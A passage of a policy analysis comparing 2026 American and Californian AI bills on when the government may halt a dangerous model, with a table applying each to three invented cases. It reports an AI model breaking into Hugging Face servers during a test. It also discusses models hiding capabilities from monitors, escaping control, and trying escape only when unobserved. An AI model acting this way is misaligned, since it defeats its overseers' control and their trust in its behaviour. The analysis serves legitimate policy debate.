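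The government could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the Amazon report, with the bypass method removed, and the dates and results of CAISI's tests. Those documents should show whether the bypass unlocked the abilities of Mythos 5 and what officials knew when they called Anthropic. Any intelligence that a foreign service was already trying to use Fable 5 would probably have to stay secret, but a judge or the four members of Congress who offered to hold a classified meeting could review it in private.

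## Triggers written for AI in the bills of 2026

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5, no American law set out when the government may stop an AI model, so he used export controls. The Institute for Law & AI thought that, whether or not he was right to act, it was a serious problem that officials had to improvise with legally doubtful powers and gave the company no due process. It wanted Congress to pass a law as soon as possible.

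Members of Congress, California's government and Anthropic have all drafted triggers for such a law, but none was in force by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were then discussing a power to block unsafe models. Any bill that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The drafts are still worth comparing because their drafters wrote them for AI and had to decide whether a test result should be enough to trigger the law.

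### Waiting for an incident

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office described it as a power to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". That description would cover a capability finding, but the bill does not. The secretary of homeland security could give an order only after determining that "a covered incident has occurred", which means one of four things:

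- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

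The government could sometimes act before anyone was harmed, because a model that hid an ability from its monitors would qualify. But the model must have done something "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) There is a good reason to exclude tests, since developers would be tempted to run easier ones if a bad result could lead to a shutdown.

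But the exclusion may also protect a model that escapes from a test. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", as Roll Call reported. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which plainly doesn't cover a model loose on another company's servers. The bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, though, and a company facing a shutdown would surely rely on those words. One more sentence in the bill would fix this problem, which Lieu probably didn't have in mind, since his text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

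The secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and could range from suspending some accounts to shutting down the model. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime, and if the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, which is odd for a power meant for sudden incidents.

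Officials could also require companies to have responses ready, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, for "a credible risk" of an incident. The emergency section would not let the secretary order a company to use those responses until an incident had happened.

### An imminent risk to more than 50 people

The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July, does not require an incident. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Damage of $1 billion also qualifies, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from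 Rep. Trahan's office. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades its developer's or user's control.

A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The risk has to be present but the deaths can apparently be years away, as under American waste law. A model that can help make a biological weapon arguably poses a present risk even on a secure server, since somebody might steal it. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use.

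On that reading, though, nearly every catastrophic risk is also imminent, and Congress would not need both terms. Judges try to give each word in a statute some effect. The bill also treats the two kinds of risk differently. Large developers must report catastrophic risks in general, while outside evaluators must refer only imminent ones to the secretary, within 72 hours. A judge would therefore probably want more than proof that a risk existed.

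The procedure is much stricter than Lutnick's in June. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the fault unless the danger was too urgent to allow it. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and a court could then review it. In December, Trahan published a revised version, so far without Obernolte, that keeps a power to block dangerous models.

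Anthropic's draft bill has a similar trigger but gives the decision to a judge. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). According to Politico's account, as relayed in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the government could seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from the model creating or releasing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's controls.

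Outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would periodically assess companies and models. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

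Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would almost certainly consider that harm anyway, but the one-sided instruction could matter in a close case. A bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until a judge agreed to stop it.

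### Emergencies without a stated threshold

Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described an emergency authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". A serious danger could involve far fewer than 50 deaths, but "immediate" is if anything stricter than "imminent". A model that might help somebody make a biological weapon in a year would be a serious danger but hardly an immediate one.

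Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Those measures would place government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power would be the main one available for the first 18 months, so officials would be tempted to treat every worrying test result as an immediate danger.

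On 18 November, California's government published recommendations that include an emergency shutdown authority. The triggers in the state and federal proposals are undefined, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog's commentary. California already uses imminence to set reporting deadlines. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* A mistake about imminence under that rule means one hurried report for a company, but a mistaken shutdown could take a product away from millions of people.

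KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that California legislators introduced bills on 7 December that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI. A shutdown plan does not by itself give the state power to order a company to use it. Anthropic's draft would rule out that power by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on the ground of catastrophic risk.

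### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check the models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials would not have to prove that harm was near, because the government could withhold approval if it still had doubts. A developer's admission that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability could be a good reason to refuse approval, even though it is weak evidence of an emergency.

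OpenAI's June blueprint also includes compulsory testing before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator could not block a model, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the government had too few staff to finish tests on time, OpenAI's system would allow dangerous models to be released untested, while Schiff's would presumably delay harmless ones.

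Approval before release also does little about a model that is dangerous inside the company. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone had to decide whether to release it. The SAFE AI Act would handle this somewhat better, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations had asked the Senate in September to require something similar, along with binding standards set by the government. But a model could still escape during the tests.

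### The three invented cases

The table shows whether each proposal would let the government act in the three invented cases. "Open" means the known wording supports either answer.

| Proposal | Unreleased model | Bypassed model | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill | No, because a test result is not an incident | No, unless somebody has misused the model | Open, because the break-in began in a test |
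| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Open, because the risk may be "present" even on a secure server | Open, depending on the scale of harm and what other models can do | Open, because nobody has shown a risk to more than 50 people |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not, because neither release nor theft is near | Open, because the likely harm may be too small | Open, because nobody has shown a risk to more than 50 people |
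| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | Probably not, because the danger is serious but not immediate | Open, because an attack could come any day but nobody is known to plan one | Probably, until a search rules out other copies |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, without any emergency, because release needs approval | Open, depending on whether officials can withdraw an approval | Probably not, because nobody had proposed to release the model |
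| California's recommendation | Open, for lack of a defined trigger | Open, for lack of a defined trigger | Open, for lack of a defined trigger |

A single real misuse might bring the bypassed model under the kill-switch bill. The bill defines a loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, and a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital is arguably doing that. Lieu and Moran presumably meant models that go wrong by themselves, but their definition is broader.

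The 50-person threshold causes more difficulty. In the hypothetical hospital example, a public bypass led to a 3.24% chance of serious harm within 30 days. If one such attack in 20 killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the chance of meeting the threshold would be about 0.16%, or 1 in 600. A judge might not call that "material". Smaller attacks might not be counted together. Suppose a gang used the bypass on 30 hospitals and seriously injured three patients at each, for a total of 90. The FRONTIER Act counts the harm from "a single incident", so the government would have to persuade a judge that the whole campaign was one incident.

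The FRONTIER Act summary also limits the first kind of harm, help with weapons, to assistance "not otherwise publicly available". This is part of a necessity test, since officials must consider what other models can do. If Anthropic was right that older and rival models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found, Lutnick would have had trouble using this part of the definition in June.

### Foreseeable harm and imminent harm

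The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require a risk to be foreseeable as well as imminent. Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a sensible person could have predicted that kind of harm. A test result can be excellent evidence of foreseeability. If a test shows that a model helps beginners through the hard parts of making a biological weapon, its developer can't later claim that an attack carried out with the model's help was unforeseeable. But the result, like any capability finding, doesn't show when an attack would happen.

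A case can therefore satisfy one of the two words but not the other. In the unreleased model case, the harm is foreseeable but not imminent. In the escaped model case, the danger is imminent, but nobody knows what the model will do next. Few people would have predicted what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A trigger that requires both could exclude both cases. A judge would probably find that the escaped model meets the trigger by asking only whether some serious harm of the listed kinds was foreseeable, but that reading would not cover the unreleased model, because its harm is still not imminent.

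A government lawyer could reply that Anthropic's draft requires an imminent *risk*, not imminent deaths. Under the last-window reading, officials could then act on a test result once the developer had set a date for posting the weights. The developer would answer that "imminent" then adds very little, since most models eventually have a release date.

Congress could settle the argument by borrowing the test for imminent danger from workplace safety law. A danger would count as imminent if serious harm could reasonably be expected before the regular review was finished. The test requires such a review, and the SAFE AI Act would create one for dangerous models.

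Foreseeability may also make developers less candid. In court, a government lawyer would quote Anthropic's admission that it cannot confidently place Mythos 5.1 below its CB-1 threshold. A company that expected this might publish fewer such admissions. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related concern about requiring developers to report every escape. Developers might respond by training models not to try to escape, which would be good, or they might end up with models that try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in either case, so outsiders could not tell from the number of reports which had happened.

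### Too late, or too easy to abuse

The threshold in Anthropic's draft concerns the harm that a model threatens to do, although some headlines gave the impression that 50 people would have to die before the government could act. A better objection is that the draft could delay the reporting of a danger. Evaluators would assess companies only periodically, and the 72 hours would not start until they had finished. If they came every six months, a danger that appeared a week after one visit might go unreported for most of that time. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would work continuously with the largest developers and could inspect their records at any time.

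Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft would prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model, override some state AI laws, and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act's July version also made the commerce secretary's order the only federal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary could issue it without first going to court.

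Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on overriding other laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. These promises do not change the provisions on the 50-person threshold and the judge.

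The June order is the best argument for requiring a judge's approval. Even Hashim, who dislikes the draft, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, a judge would have refused to take Fable 5 offline, and millions of users would have kept a product that posed no unusual danger. But if the administration's account is right, waiting for a judge would have left the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 open to the public during the proceedings. A draft that let the government impose a short hold before the hearing would have limited the damage in either case.

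Critics of looser triggers fear abuse by officials more than delayed government action. Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes one critic who called broad executive authority over AI "ripe for abuse no matter the administration" and warned that requiring approval would slow releases and keep new companies out. Frazier's warning about emergency powers becoming normal applies especially to California's proposal and to the first 18 months of the SAFE AI Act.

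Supporters of the bills can reasonably reply that officials already have a vague power. Lutnick relied on an "unacceptable risk", a looser phrase than "serious and immediate danger", and he set no end date. But a new law would reduce the scope for abuse only if it replaced that power. If Congress added an emergency power and left the export rules alone, a future commerce secretary could choose whichever was easier to use.

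*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favour laws such as California's that make companies disclose more about their models, so that officials have better evidence when they decide. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a short hold should need less than a long shutdown. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow that principle, but they could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline.
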